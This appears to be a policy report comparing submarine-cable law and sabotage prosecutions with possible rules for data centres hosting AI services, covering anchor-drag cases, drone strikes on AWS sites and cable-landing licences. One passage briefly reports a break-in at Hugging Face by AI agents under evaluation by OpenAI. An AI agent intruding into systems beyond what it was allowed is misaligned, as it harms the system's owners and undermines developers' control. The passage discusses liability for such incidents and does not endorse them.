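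Small fines made some sense when the typical offender was a careless fisherman who could also face a civil claim for the repair, but they make less sense against sabotage. *Cables, Pipelines and the Polar Seabed* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Development Policy, a Swedish research institute, argues that both treaties assume that damage is accidental, and that a dragged anchor suits a saboteur because the crew can always blame bad weather or poor seamanship. Higher penalties alone would not change that, because even a ten-year sentence will not deter anyone whose flag state will not investigate.

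### What a data-centre offence would add

The cable treaties require states to make damaging a cable an offence, which filled a gap in the law at sea. No such gap exists on land, where setting fire to a data centre is already a crime under the host state's law. The host state also has reasons to prosecute, since the fire threatens its firefighters, its power grid and its reputation with investors. A flag state seldom has a comparable stake when one of its ships breaks a cable.

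A hacker who shuts down the hospitals' AI service from a fourth country is in roughly the same position as the captain, because the government with power over him has lost nothing and the governments that were harmed cannot reach him. States have already done more about this problem for hacking than for cables. The UN Cybercrime Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires its members to punish deliberate unauthorised access to computer systems and serious interference with them. It also provides for extradition, and a member that refuses to hand over a suspect solely because he is its own citizen must put the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks. UNCLOS has no such rule for someone who cuts a cable. The convention binds only the states that ratify it, but a separate treaty on hacking data centres would mostly repeat it. On extradition, computer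 crime law is a better model for cable law than the reverse.

The Cybercrime Convention's hacking offences require intent, whereas the 1884 cable offence also covers culpable negligence. This difference matters for the breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating, because an offence that requires human intent fits badly if no person meant the break-in to happen. A negligence offence could apply to a company that let such agents run without proper precautions, and a defence like the 1884 one would protect a company that had taken them.

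A court can judge a captain's care against charts that show where the cables lie, but developers have no equally settled list of precautions for testing an agent, so prosecutors would be setting the standard after the event. Companies might also conceal incidents if a report could lead to a criminal charge. These objections don't rule out an offence, but together they favour agreeing on the precautions before creating one.

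The cable treaties are a weaker model for compensating customers abroad. The 1884 Convention preserves civil claims for damages, and UNCLOS covers the cost of repairs only where one cable owner damages another's cable. Neither provides compensation for people who lost their connection. A data-centre treaty could require the host state to let foreign hospitals claim in its courts on the same terms as local ones, but that would be a new rule. Even then, a hacker is unlikely to have the money, so hospitals would be better protected by a contract that makes an insured operator pay.

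A common offence would need to define what it protects. The 1884 drafters could write "submarine cable" and be understood. The International Institute of Communications finds no agreed definition of protected communications infrastructure, and existing instruments barely mention data centres. A definition by size or power use would be easy to check but might miss a small building that runs a hospital's only AI service. A definition by use would force states to discuss what the chips are doing, whereas the cable rules let them avoid discussing use.

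The wartime exception would also suit data centres poorly, because one data centre may serve both a foreign hospital and the host state's army. If a treaty copied Article XV, a neutral customer state would lose its protection as soon as the host went to war.

If states negotiate such an offence, the 1887 protocol is worth copying. A government can join UNCLOS, promise to legislate and then do nothing for decades. A data-centre treaty could withhold membership until a state had submitted its law and another body had read it. This would slow the treaty down, as a similar condition did in the 1880s, but the members would at least have the offence in their law.

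### Paying for the lost anchor

The rule on sacrificed anchors works without a prosecutor. According to Burnett, cable owners print free 24-hour telephone numbers on the charts they give to mariners. A captain with a snagged anchor can call from the ship, cut the anchor loose and later fill in a sworn claim form. If he cannot tell whose cable it is, the coastguard may pass the claim on. UNCLOS also requires the ship to have taken all reasonable precautions beforehand, so a captain who ignored the chart should get nothing.

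The arrangement suits both sides, because the cable owner would much rather pay for an anchor than for a repair that costs millions, and the captain has a reason to report what happened instead of hiding it. The flag state does not have to investigate anyone.

A data-centre operator can face a similar choice. Suppose its engineers find an intruder in a system that serves hospitals. Disconnecting the system for six hours would stop the intruder from reaching other customers, but it would break the operator's promise of continuous service and oblige it to pay refunds. The contract in effect penalises the operator for protecting others, as if a shipowner had to bear the loss of an anchor sacrificed to save a cable. A clause modelled on Article 115 could waive those refunds, or share them among the customers whom the shutdown protected, if the operator could show from its logs that the danger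 was real and that it had taken reasonable precautions.

The clause would work best where the operator can identify the people it protected, as a captain can identify the cable. It fits less well if the operator turns away a customer it suspects of planning a crime, because the public benefits and there is no owner to bill. A government could compensate the operator from a fund or protect it from lawsuits by the rejected customer, and legal protection would be cheaper.

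Claims would also be harder to check, because an operator could easily exaggerate the business it gave up, while a missing anchor has a known price. Under the cable rule, shipowners recover the cost of the gear but not of the voyage, so an equivalent clause would cover refunds but not lost profits. The clause would also have to deal with a problem that never arises with anchors, because the shutdown that protects the other customers cuts off the hospitals for six hours. The hospitals would need a backup before they could sensibly agree to it.

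## Investigating damage and answering suspected sabotage

A law against damaging cables has little effect unless authorities can show who broke one and bring them to court. Investigators have to locate the fault, match it to a ship, get aboard, work out what the crew intended and find a court with jurisdiction to try them. Finland, Sweden, Taiwan and Hong Kong have attempted this since 2023, with outcomes ranging from three and a half years in prison to a fine of about US$500. Investigators can now locate the fault and identify the ship fairly reliably. Most failures have come later, over access to the ship, proof of intent or jurisdiction.

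### From the fault to the ship

On 25 December 2024 the *Eagle S*, a Cook Islands-flagged tanker, was sailing from the Russian port of Ust-Luga to the Mediterranean when one of its anchors fell to the seabed. *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025) gives the prosecutors' timeline. At 12.26 pm the anchor damaged EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. At 3.20 pm the Finnish authorities called the ship to ask about its anchors, and two officers answered that both were up and secured. Between 6.04 and 6.44 pm the anchor damaged four telecommunications cables. The crew hauled in the chain on Finnish orders at about 6.50 pm, after the anchor had dragged for some 90 kilometres.

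A break is easy to time because the signal or current stops. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System, so investigators can list the vessels that were over the cable at that moment. Mok describes Nordic Warden, a British system that uses AI to analyse these broadcasts and warn northern European states about risky ships. But a crew can switch off its transmitter, and several ships may cross a busy route within minutes of each other, so physical traces also help. Finnish investigators found the *Eagle S*'s anchor on the seabed. After damage to the Balticconnector gas pipeline and telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia in October 2023, they followed a trail of more than 80 kilometres, recovered an anchor and identified the *Newnew Polar Bear*, a Hong Kong-registered container ship that was missing one.

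A slow response was the weak point in the *Eagle S* case. Finland took nearly three hours to contact the ship after the first break, and the second break came two and three-quarter hours after that. If the crew had stopped when Finland called, the last four cables would not have broken.

### Getting aboard

Finland urged the *Eagle S* into its territorial sea, where the Defence Forces and the Coast Guard took control of it without needing the flag state's consent, as the lawyer Johannes Ipsen recounts in *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). This worked only because the ship entered those waters. The ship's officers later argued that Finland had forced it to enter, but the district court considered this irrelevant.

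Other ships have stayed beyond European authorities' control. In November 2024 the Chinese ship *Yi Peng 3* dragged its anchor for more than 180 nautical miles over a day and a half and broke C-Lion1, the only cable between Finland and Germany. European investigators boarded the ship, but China led the inquiry, Mok reports, and Chinese officials were present when the investigators questioned the crew. The *Newnew Polar Bear* had left for home by the Arctic route, and China later chose to prosecute its captain itself.

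Once a ship is in port, the authorities can detain it without proof that it damaged a cable. Under port-state control, they inspect foreign ships for safety and can hold a defective ship until its owner repairs it. On 3 January 2025 a Finnish court refused to release the *Eagle S* from criminal seizure, according to Dawn's *Finnish court upholds seizure of oil tanker in undersea cables probe* (2025). Five days later Finland's transport agency separately detained the tanker because of its defects, so it would have had to stay in port even if the criminal seizure had been lifted.

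### What the crew intended

Investigators infer intent mainly from the anchor gear and from what the crew did after the anchor fell. In the *Eagle S* case, prosecutors argued that three officers knew the gear was worn out and deliberately neglected their duties, but never alleged that anyone set out to cut cables. The brake on the anchor winch was worn, a makeshift fastening held down the latch that should have stopped the chain, and the back-up steel cable had rusted and was attached in the wrong place. The prosecution also had the ship's voyage recorder, radio transcripts and WhatsApp messages. The officers replied that they had answered the Finnish call in good faith because nobody had lowered the anchor since departure, and that the engineer had blamed the loss of speed on a mechanical problem.

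A year later, on 31 December 2025, the cargo ship *Fitburg* dragged an anchor chain and part of an anchor along the seabed for about 130 kilometres on its way from St Petersburg to Israel. It crossed nine telecommunications and power cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two of the telecommunications cables (Perälä, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, 2026). This time, the Helsinki District Court found that the anchor's lock worked and that the anchor had been up when the ship left port the day before (Demokraatti, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta*, 2026). The court concluded that the anchor had gone down in Russian waters and that the captain and the bosun had acted on purpose.

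On 5 November 2026 the court sentenced the captain to three years and six months in prison and the bosun to two years and ten months. They must also pay about €1.9 million in damages between them. *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (Reuters, in gCaptain, 2026) reports that both men deny wrongdoing and that the captain will appeal.

Evidence that the *Fitburg*'s anchor gear was sound helped to convict its crew, while the *Eagle S*'s officers could blame worn-out gear. A saboteur could exploit this by choosing a badly maintained ship, so ports have good reason to inspect anchor gear routinely and keep the results. A recent clean report makes it harder for a crew to claim that the anchor fell by accident.

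Sweden reached the opposite conclusion from the one Finland reached in the *Fitburg* case, and did so much faster. Sweden seized a ship after a cable to Latvia broke on 26 January 2025, and the prosecutor released it on 3 February. He could establish only that bad weather, poor equipment and poor seamanship had contributed to the break, and no sabotage prosecution followed.

### Which country may try them

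Finland's first attempt to prosecute failed on jurisdiction. Under Article 97 of UNCLOS, only the flag state or the accused's home country may prosecute a ship's crew after a collision "or any other incident of navigation" outside the territorial sea. States adopted this rule in response to the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, when an international court allowed Turkey to try a French officer over a collision on the high seas. On 3 October 2025 the Helsinki District Court decided that the *Eagle S* cable breaks were an incident of navigation, because the anchor gear had failed and the alleged negligence concerned the officers' duties on board. The ship was registered in the Cook Islands, its captain was Georgian and its officers were from Georgia and India, so Finland could not try them.

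Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law, called the result "completely unreasonable", since it protected any crew whose flag state did not care. On 27 August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed it unanimously. The CMI Database, which summarises maritime judgments, gives the reasoning in three steps:

1. A crime takes place where its effects occur as well as where the offender acts. The alleged crime therefore took place both in Finland and on the ship, and Finland and the Cook Islands both had jurisdiction.
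2. Article 97 removes Finland's jurisdiction only for an incident comparable to a collision, whose consequences nobody intended. The fall of the anchor fitted that description. Dragging it for more than three further hours, after giving the authorities false information, did not.
3. Where two states have a claim, Article 59 of UNCLOS calls for a fair solution in light of all the interests involved. Most of the harm was in Finland, so Finland could hear the case.

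This reasoning is weakest in its treatment of the drafting history. A 1956 commentary on the article's predecessor gives damage to a submarine cable as an example of an incident of navigation, but the court held that this made no difference. The officers had until 26 October to ask the Supreme Court for leave to appeal. They have all left Finland, according to *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026), so a conviction may be hard to enforce. The *Fitburg* defendants, by contrast, stayed in the country under travel bans.

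The ruling may also make by far the largest damages claim, about €105 million from the owners of EstLink 2, harder to win. That cable broke at 12.26 pm, before the Finnish call, when the event may still have been an accident. Martin takes the ruling to mean that the initial drop would not have been prosecutable. The appeal court revived the claims for damages along with the charges, so the owners may still recover something if they persuade the trial court that the officers were already at fault when the cable broke.

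Finnish jurisdiction outside the territorial sea thus depends partly on the crew's state of mind. The *Fitburg* court accepted the case because it concerned intentional crimes with consequences in Finland. A careless captain who breaks one cable and stops when told to could probably be prosecuted only by his flag state or his home country, even though the cable treaties make culpable negligence an offence. The customer state in the running example, whose hospitals lose a cable 100 nautical miles offshore, should therefore call the ship at once and record the answer. The call gives the crew a chance to stop, and if they lie, the record makes them much easier to prosecute.

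The definition of the offence matters too. In the *Eagle S* case, the district court rejected the most serious charge, aggravated criminal mischief, partly because Finland's spare cables had kept the disruption small. Elisa, which lost three international connections, told the court that its customers had barely noticed. The court also refused to count other cables that the ship might have hit. In the *Fitburg* case, the same court convicted on the same charge, which English-language reports translate as aggravated sabotage, and did count the danger to cables and a pipeline that the anchor crossed without damaging. A law that requires serious disruption is more lenient towards attackers who strike a well-protected country. The law should instead punish deliberately endangering a cable, and courts should consider the size of the disruption at sentencing.

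### Relying on the flag state, or on the territorial sea

Hong Kong, the flag state of the *Newnew Polar Bear*, did prosecute the ship's captain, Wan Wenguo. It held him from 2024, and lawyers argued for months about jurisdiction. On 18 November 2026, a month before the trial, prosecutors dropped the criminal damage charge because they could not find key witnesses. Wan was fined about US$500 for two breaches of navigation rules, and the shipping company about US$200. According to Mok's *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (2026), this is all that Finland and Estonia got for repairs that cost €35 million to €40 million. Mok considers the outcome convenient for the authorities. That may be so, but three years is also enough time for witnesses to disappear.

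Taiwan had an easier task in one case because the ship was in its territorial sea. In February 2025 the *Hong Tai 58*, a Chinese vessel registered in Togo, cut TPKM3, a cable between the Penghu islands and Taiwan's main island. Prosecutors charged the captain in April, and on 12 June a court in Tainan sentenced him to three years for intentional damage. China took no part in the investigation. Taiwan also had jurisdiction in the case of the *Hai Hong Gong 66*, but prosecutors decided in 2026 not to charge its captain, according to *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* (Tong, 2026).

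| Ship | Date and what it hit | What decided the case | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Newnew Polar Bear* | October 2023: gas pipeline and telecommunications cables | Missing witnesses | Damage charge dropped, small fines | Three years |
| *Eagle S* | 25 December 2024: one power and four telecommunications cables | Whether the breaks were an incident of navigation | Dismissed in 2025, revived in 2026 | 20 months to the appeal ruling |
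| Ship seized by Sweden | 26 January 2025: Sweden–Latvia cable | Weather, equipment and seamanship | Released | Eight days |
| *Hong Tai 58* | February 2025: TPKM3 | Location in the territorial sea | Three years in prison | About four months |
| *Fitburg* | 31 December 2025: two telecommunications cables | Working anchor lock and a raised anchor | Prison for two men, captain appealing | Ten months |

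### How much of it is sabotage

The ICPC usually estimates 150 to 200 cable faults a year worldwide. *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era* attributes about 30% of breaks to dragged anchors, and most to fishing and other human activity. Opderbeck cites a count by the Insikt Group, a team of security analysts, of at least 44 damage incidents between February 2024 and June 2025. The count includes damage whatever the cause, so it is not a count of attacks, and it is well below the number of faults the industry would normally expect in 17 months.

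Those who think most of the breaks were accidents can point to the Swedish finding and the decrepit condition of the *Eagle S*. In August 2026 officials from several North Sea and Baltic countries told Martin that their governments were increasingly confident that the Baltic incidents were accidental and that the Kremlin had not directed them. Old, badly run tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have become common in the Baltic, which is only 55 metres deep on average, so one would expect more breaks.

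People who suspect a campaign think there have been too many incidents to be coincidence. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that his government did not believe random things suddenly happen quite often. Less than two weeks earlier, a Swedish prosecutor had found only bad weather and bad seamanship to blame. Opderbeck reports a widespread belief that Russia instigated the Baltic breaks in retaliation for the 2022 sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines. The *Fitburg* verdict, which came after the officials spoke to Martin, strengthens the case for a campaign. The court found that two men deliberately dragged an anchor over ten cables and pipelines.

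It does not show who, if anyone, told them to. The same question remains open off Taiwan, where the two main cables to the Matsu islands failed in February 2023. The authorities linked both failures to Chinese vessels, but Tong notes that public evidence did not establish that Beijing had ordered the damage. Most breaks appear to be accidents and a few deliberate, and there is little public evidence of government orders. A drafter can still write rules for the early steps of an investigation, because those steps are the same in each case. Sanctions or a military response, however, depend on showing that a government was responsible.

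### Cables in war

The law of armed conflict replaces part of this framework once states are fighting. An attacker may strike an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the attacker must take precautions and may not cause civilian harm excessive in relation to that advantage. A specific rule on cables in the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbids an occupying army to seize or destroy those linking occupied territory to a neutral country except in absolute necessity, and requires restoration and compensation when peace is made. The rule offers little protection to a cable on the high seas between two unoccupied countries.

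The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations. It does not bind states, but government lawyers consult it. According to Opderbeck, it gives no clear answer on whether a cable on the high seas can be a valid military target or what response is appropriate if someone damages one. An army may send orders through a cable that also carries bank payments for neutral countries, whose companies may own part of it. Attacking the cable would hurt people who have no part in the war, but exempting it entirely would let armies protect their communications by sending them over civilian cables.

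### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a fire broke out at an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The company first said that "objects" had struck the building and started the fire, 404 Media reported. Some 60 AWS services went down, and customers in the UAE and Bahrain lost access. About 36 hours after the first impact, Amazon blamed drones. Its notice, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, described direct hits on two buildings in the UAE and damage to a third in Bahrain from a strike nearby. Amazon reported structural damage and power loss and warned of a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

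The disruption reached well beyond Amazon. Georgia Tech describes widespread trouble in the UAE's banking system. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation took place on 1 March. UNIDIR counts all three sites as targets, although Amazon's account leaves open whether anyone targeted the Bahrain site.

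According to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026), AWS confirmed on 24 March that its service in Bahrain was disrupted after drone attacks. It helped customers move to servers elsewhere in the world but did not specify the damage. The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced on 21 July that they had targeted AWS infrastructure in Bahrain again. This announcement is evidence of intent but not of damage.

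Whether the strikes were lawful depends on how the buildings were used. Just Security, a law journal, says the law of armed conflict clearly applied, since Iran's bombardment began an international armed conflict with both Gulf states. The Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and gave a military reason for them. Some evidence suggests that armies use such buildings. Fortune (2026) notes that Pentagon networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, and RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* lists AWS among the companies with long-term contracts with the Israeli military. But neither source shows what ran in these three buildings. American rules require providers to keep government and military data in the United States or on its bases unless they have special authorisation, and Just Security knew of none for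 the Gulf.

Experts disagree. Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the site was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. Buzatu (2026) argues in *Bombing Clouds* that data centres supporting military AI may in some circumstances become military objectives. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant legal view, a facility that contributes effectively to military action can become a target as a whole. If a hospital's AI service ran on the third floor of such a facility, its protection would depend on whether the attacker judged the expected civilian harm excessive. SMEX, a digital-rights group, holds that data centres should not be lawful targets and that governments and operators must take precautions to prevent them from becoming so.

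Boulanin also thought the UAE could bring a legal case. (Euronews mistakenly describes the drones as American.) The UAE would need a court whose jurisdiction Iran accepts, which is a serious obstacle. A bank that lost its service would have to rely on its contract with Amazon, but cloud contracts commonly excuse the provider for acts of war.

A customer state can ask an operator for a contract that keeps military work out of the buildings serving its hospitals. The strikes also strengthen the case for spare capacity in a second country. Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that customers can keep running if one fails, but the outages in the UAE affected two at once.

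### Anchors, drones and intruders

| | Dragged anchor | Drone strike | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Time of the break, ship tracks, the anchor | Wreckage, radar, often a public claim | Access logs, malicious code |
| Who holds it | Cable owner, coastguard and crew | Host state's armed forces | The operator |
| What usually stays unclear | Whether the crew meant it, and on whose orders | Whether the building was the target, and a lawful one | Who did it, and for whom |

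When an anchor damages a cable, as happened in the Gulf, investigators usually know which ship was responsible within hours, but its crew's purpose may remain in dispute for years. A network intrusion is harder to trace from the outset, because an intruder can work through other people's computers in several countries and may alter the logs before leaving. If somebody shuts down the hospitals' AI service this way, the operator will have the best evidence, but it may be liable to the hospitals and has reason to be selective about what it hands over.

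For that reason, shared evidence standards are the most useful thing to borrow. The *Eagle S* prosecutors could reconstruct the day almost minute by minute because ships have to carry a recorder and the coastguard kept its own record of the call. A data-centre rule could require operators to log who entered the building or the system, what they changed and when the power failed. Clocks would be synchronised, and somebody else would hold a copy of the logs. The logs need not cover what customers asked the model to do. Operators will object, fairly, that even these logs reveal something about their customers and their security. A neutral custodian who opens the copy only after an incident would partly address this.

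Joint investigation can also carry over to AI infrastructure. European investigators were aboard the *Yi Peng 3* but did not control the questioning, so an agreement between a host state and a customer state should give visiting investigators the right to ask questions directly and take away copies of the evidence. Given what happened in Hong Kong, it should also set a deadline for witness statements. These terms suit an outage that both governments want to explain, but they will fail if the host state's own intelligence service is the suspect.

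Port-state powers are the hardest to reproduce. Finland could hold a defective tanker because it was in Finland, and detention cost the shipowner money but did Finns little harm. The customer state has no data centre on its territory to hold. It could suspend the operator's licence to sell, but this would cut off the hospitals it was trying to protect. It can more sensibly bar the operator from new public contracts until an independent inspector confirms that the operator has fixed the fault. A large operator may not worry much about losing a small country's contracts, but it would find it harder to ignore several customer states that accepted one another's inspection reports and applied the same bar.

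## Granting permission to land a cable or host a data centre

The customer state has little leverage over the foreign operator because the operator never needed its permission to build. A cable company, by contrast, is free to lay cable on the high seas but needs permission from the government at each end to bring it ashore. When the Commercial Cable Company planned a line from Miami to Havana in 1920, it applied to Washington for one end while its Cuban namesake applied to Havana for the other, according to *The Second Assistant Secretary of State (Adee) to the Minister in Cuba*.

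Governments along the route can also delay a cable. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026) reports that cable builders find Chinese permits in the South China Sea increasingly difficult to get. The SJC-2 cable there was due at the end of 2020 but entered service in July 2025. In the Red Sea, rival authorities claim the same Yemeni waters, and the builders of 2Africa, a cable around Africa, had still not laid the long stretch that would cross them.

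### The standoff off Miami

The United States claimed the power to refuse cable landings long before a statute granted it. In 1920 the American company Western Union agreed to lay a cable from Miami to Barbados, where it would connect with the British-owned Western Telegraph Company's line from Brazil. According to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, Brazil had given the British company a monopoly that kept American companies from running cables directly between Brazil and the United States. The Miami landing would have let the British company's traffic into the United States while American companies remained shut out of Brazil.

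*Colonia vs the U.S. Navy*, an account by the British telegraph museum PK Porthcurno, describes how the cable ship *Colonia* left London on 15 July 1920 with 7,322 tons of cable aboard. At Hampton Roads in Virginia, a Western Union representative told the captain that the company had no licence to land the cable. He sailed on to Florida, where he found four American destroyers with orders to stop him, by force if necessary. But a US admiral conceded that the Navy could do nothing outside territorial waters. The *Colonia* therefore attached the end of the cable to a buoy offshore and laid the rest towards Barbados, so only the last few miles to shore were missing.

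Western Union asked the courts to restrain the Navy. In *United States v. Western Union*, a district judge accepted that the President could repel a hostile force but noted that nobody had suggested that landing a telegraph cable had a hostile purpose. The New Zealand newspaper Dominion reported in *Foreign Cables* (1921) that Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes told a House committee the suit had created an emergency. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the matter by passing the Cable Landing License Act on 27 May 1921. Wilson (1922), in *Landing and Operation of Submarine Cables in the United States*, treats the Act as confirming a policy that dated from 1869, though he admits officials had not always followed it.

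The U.S. Congress' *Act of May 27, 1921* (1921) prohibits landing or operating a cable between the United States and a foreign country without a written licence from the President. After notice and a hearing, the President may withhold or revoke a licence if doing so would help win landing rights abroad, protect American interests there or promote American security. The President may attach terms to keep rates and service fair, but may not give anyone an exclusive right to land. A court can order the owner of an unlicensed cable to remove it. The FCC now issues the licences, with the State Department's approval.

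The clause on landing rights abroad made the licence a bargaining tool, and Hughes used it at once. He was still refusing the Miami landing in July 1922, so PK Porthcurno's date of June 1922 for the end of the dispute is too early. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)* gives his reason, a long-established policy of turning away cables from countries that denied similar privileges to American companies. Western Telegraph had offered to give up its monopolies in South America, but only if the governments there agreed, and Hughes was waiting for Argentina. Reciprocity let him put pressure on South American monopolies by refusing a landing in Florida, but it also left Western Union, an American company, without its cable for two years.

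### What a licence settles

Licences now cover much more than permission to land a cable. TRAI (2023), India's telecommunications regulator, compared the rules of five other countries while reconsidering India's own. The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) updated the American rules for the first time in over two decades. CCIA's *Barriers to Subsea Cable Connectivity in Indonesia* (2026), written for a trade group of technology companies, describes one of the stricter systems. The table gives examples of each matter a licence usually settles. Lawful interception means legally authorised tapping by police or intelligence agencies.

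| Matter | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Singapore directs new cables to designated landing sites | TRAI |
| Ownership | Indonesia requires a local partner with a stake of at least 5% | CCIA |
| Duration | 25 years in the United States, the life of the cable in the UAE | FCC, TRAI |
| Access to the landing station | The Indian licensee must control the station and the equipment in it | TRAI |
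| Lawful interception | India requires monitoring equipment at the landing station | TRAI |
| Reporting | American licensees report the capacity they hold every year | FCC |
| Emergencies | India may take over a licensee's network in a war or national emergency | TRAI |

The United States also has a 5% ownership rule. Anyone who owns that much of a cable must join the licence application, so that the government learns who the owners are, whereas Indonesia's rule makes the cable's builders find an owner for the 5% share. Some companies urged India to require its licensees to hold 10% or 25% of any cable they landed, which would have given the licensees more say over capacity and prices. Others replied that small operators could not afford the stakes and that fewer cables would land in India. TRAI sided with the second group and recommended that the licensee need only own the part of the cable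 in Indian waters, or have a signed agreement giving it ownership there. Many governments also have their security agencies examine a cable's owners and equipment before they grant a licence.

### Five steps or more than twenty

Singapore's published guide lists five steps for a cable company seeking approval. The telecoms licence takes four weeks, planning permission two to three months, the port authority's committee three weeks and the land authority eight weeks, which is about six months if done one after another. The guide gives no duration for the remaining step, a consultation with the port authority.

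Indonesia's process can involve more than 20 steps and take 18 to 40 months, and some cables have waited over seven years, according to CCIA. The true gap between Indonesia and Singapore may be narrower, because CCIA lobbies for companies that want to land cables in Indonesia and Singapore's figures are government targets. Centre for International Law (2024) notes that Indonesia also requires its approval for cables in its exclusive economic zone and on its continental shelf, where UNCLOS gives every state the freedom to lay them.

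Requiring few permits does not guarantee a quick decision. The FCC aims to decide simple applications within 45 days of announcing them and most others within 90. But *Modernizing Subsea Cable Oversight*, a paper by the American telecoms trade association TIA, puts the wait at well over three years in some recent cases, up from about nine months five years earlier. Australia's regulator must decide within 25 business days on a cable inside a protection zone, where the law already restricts anchoring and fishing, and within 60 on one outside, with limited extensions.

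The ITU's advisory body on cable resilience recommends that each government name a single contact point to coordinate its agencies (ITU, 2026). It also recommends a voluntary directory of these contacts, so that companies can ask them about permits and timelines.

Cable companies can land elsewhere if a country's terms are too onerous. CCIA cites Malaysia, which in November 2020 withdrew an exemption that had let foreign ships work on cables in its waters. Two large systems, Bifrost and Apricot, then bypassed Malaysia and landed in Indonesia, and Malaysia later restored the exemption. The ship rule was probably not the only reason, since TeleGeography explains that Apricot's builders chose a route east of the Philippines to avoid the South China Sea. The example also fits oddly with CCIA's case against Indonesia, whose own rules on foreign ships were strict. Still, a host country that adds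 conditions has to consider the terms its neighbours offer.

### Sharing a cable and the building where it lands

Each member of a consortium receives a share of the cable, which may be a whole fibre pair (two fibres, one for each direction), a fraction of a pair or an amount of capacity. TRAI describes newer cables with 12 to 24 pairs, in which members can invest only in the stretches they need. One company in each country, the landing party, holds the licence and deals with the government. It can own a small share of the cable or, in some countries, none.

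A company can also use a cable without joining the consortium. It can lease capacity for a short time or buy an indefeasible right of use (IRU), a long-term right to a set amount of capacity that the owner cannot simply take back. An IRU gives the holder much of the security of ownership but no say in running the cable. A country with no stake in a cable could therefore have a dependable claim on some of its capacity.

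A company that owns a fibre pair may still depend on a competitor's landing station, and the competitor can overcharge for space or for the connection to the land network. Open-access rules limit this power. TRAI recommended that Indian companies landing domestic cables be required to give one another equal access to their stations. For international cables, it recommended letting licensed owners of fibre pairs extend them to equipment on their own premises without a separate landing permit, provided they met the security and interception rules there. Some companies wanted the government to pay up to $5 million for each cable that landed in a neutral station open to every carrier.

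Trade agreements sometimes contain such rules. The telecommunications chapter of the CPTPP, an agreement among mostly Pacific countries, requires members to ensure that a dominant company controlling a landing station gives suppliers from other members access to it. According to CCIA, the recent trade deal between the United States and Indonesia requires Indonesia to grant exceptions for foreign vessels that install cables, but not for those that repair them. Even for installation, Indonesia still requires in practice that the national shipowners' association confirm that no member's ship is available. The association's members have little reason to confirm this, because they would lose the work.

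### When the biggest users began to build

Companies such as Google used to buy capacity from telecom carriers. *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* (Mauldin, 2026) traces the shift to investing in cables to Google's stake in the Unity consortium, whose cable opened in 2010. Mauldin's list of cables with money from the large technology companies grew from 20 entries in its first version, in 2017, to more than 60 by August 2026. TeleGeography reports that content and cloud companies accounted for at least 80% of bandwidth demand across the Atlantic, across the Pacific and within Asia in 2024. As recently as 2016, internet backbone carriers still accounted for most demand worldwide.

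Some newer cables have a single owner. Meta's planned Waterworth system would run for 50,000 kilometres with 24 fibre pairs and cost $10 billion, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank that asks whether one corporation should own so much of the network. The practical argument in favour is that large companies build cables where they are needed. *How Different Regions Are Rethinking Their Approaches to Subsea Cables* (Besch, Munga and colleagues, 2025) describes American technology companies as the dominant builders of new cables in Africa, where routes are few and outages are therefore more serious.

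The shift towards cables owned by technology companies weakened reciprocity. When a national telephone company owned each end of a cable, each needed the other, and a government that refused a foreign cable could expect the same treatment. A technology company may own the whole cable and need only a local partner to hold the licence. Staple, the founder of TeleGeography, argues in *The coming fight over big tech's subsea cables* that most countries gave these companies landing rights for modest fees and a few security conditions, such as police access to the landing station. He now sees landing rights as a source of bargaining power that governments have neglected, and asks, for example, whether cable owners with market power should have to offer some capacity to rival services at cost.

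Open-access rules have also become somewhat less effective. They were meant for companies that sell capacity, and a company that fills a cable with its own traffic may have none for sale. One company told TRAI that India should license such private cables separately, on condition that their owners did not sell capacity to others. Staple's proposal would instead make private owners sell some of their capacity.

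### Hosting under another state's law

A state that wants a data centre has to attract an operator and agree on terms, as it would with a cable owner, but there is no standard licence to start from. Energy Connects' *AI infrastructure is an energy decision before it is a technology decision* describes Gulf deals that combine American export licences for chips, investment by the host government, contracts with Western cloud companies and training for local workers. A different regulator oversees each part. The article, an opinion piece, argues that gas pipelines have stronger contractual protection against political change than these data centres do.

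A Carnegie Endowment paper on data-centre competitiveness argues that the countries hosting the buildout will shape who controls AI and what values it contains. That overstates the host's influence if a foreign company owns the chips and the model. A host that wants computing power for its own universities or ministries has to ask for it in the agreement, and it can adapt terms used for cables. Indonesia's compulsory 5% local stake would be a poor model, because it makes a local company invest even if it sees no commercial reason to. A right to buy a fixed share of the capacity would suit the host better, since the host could decline to use it.

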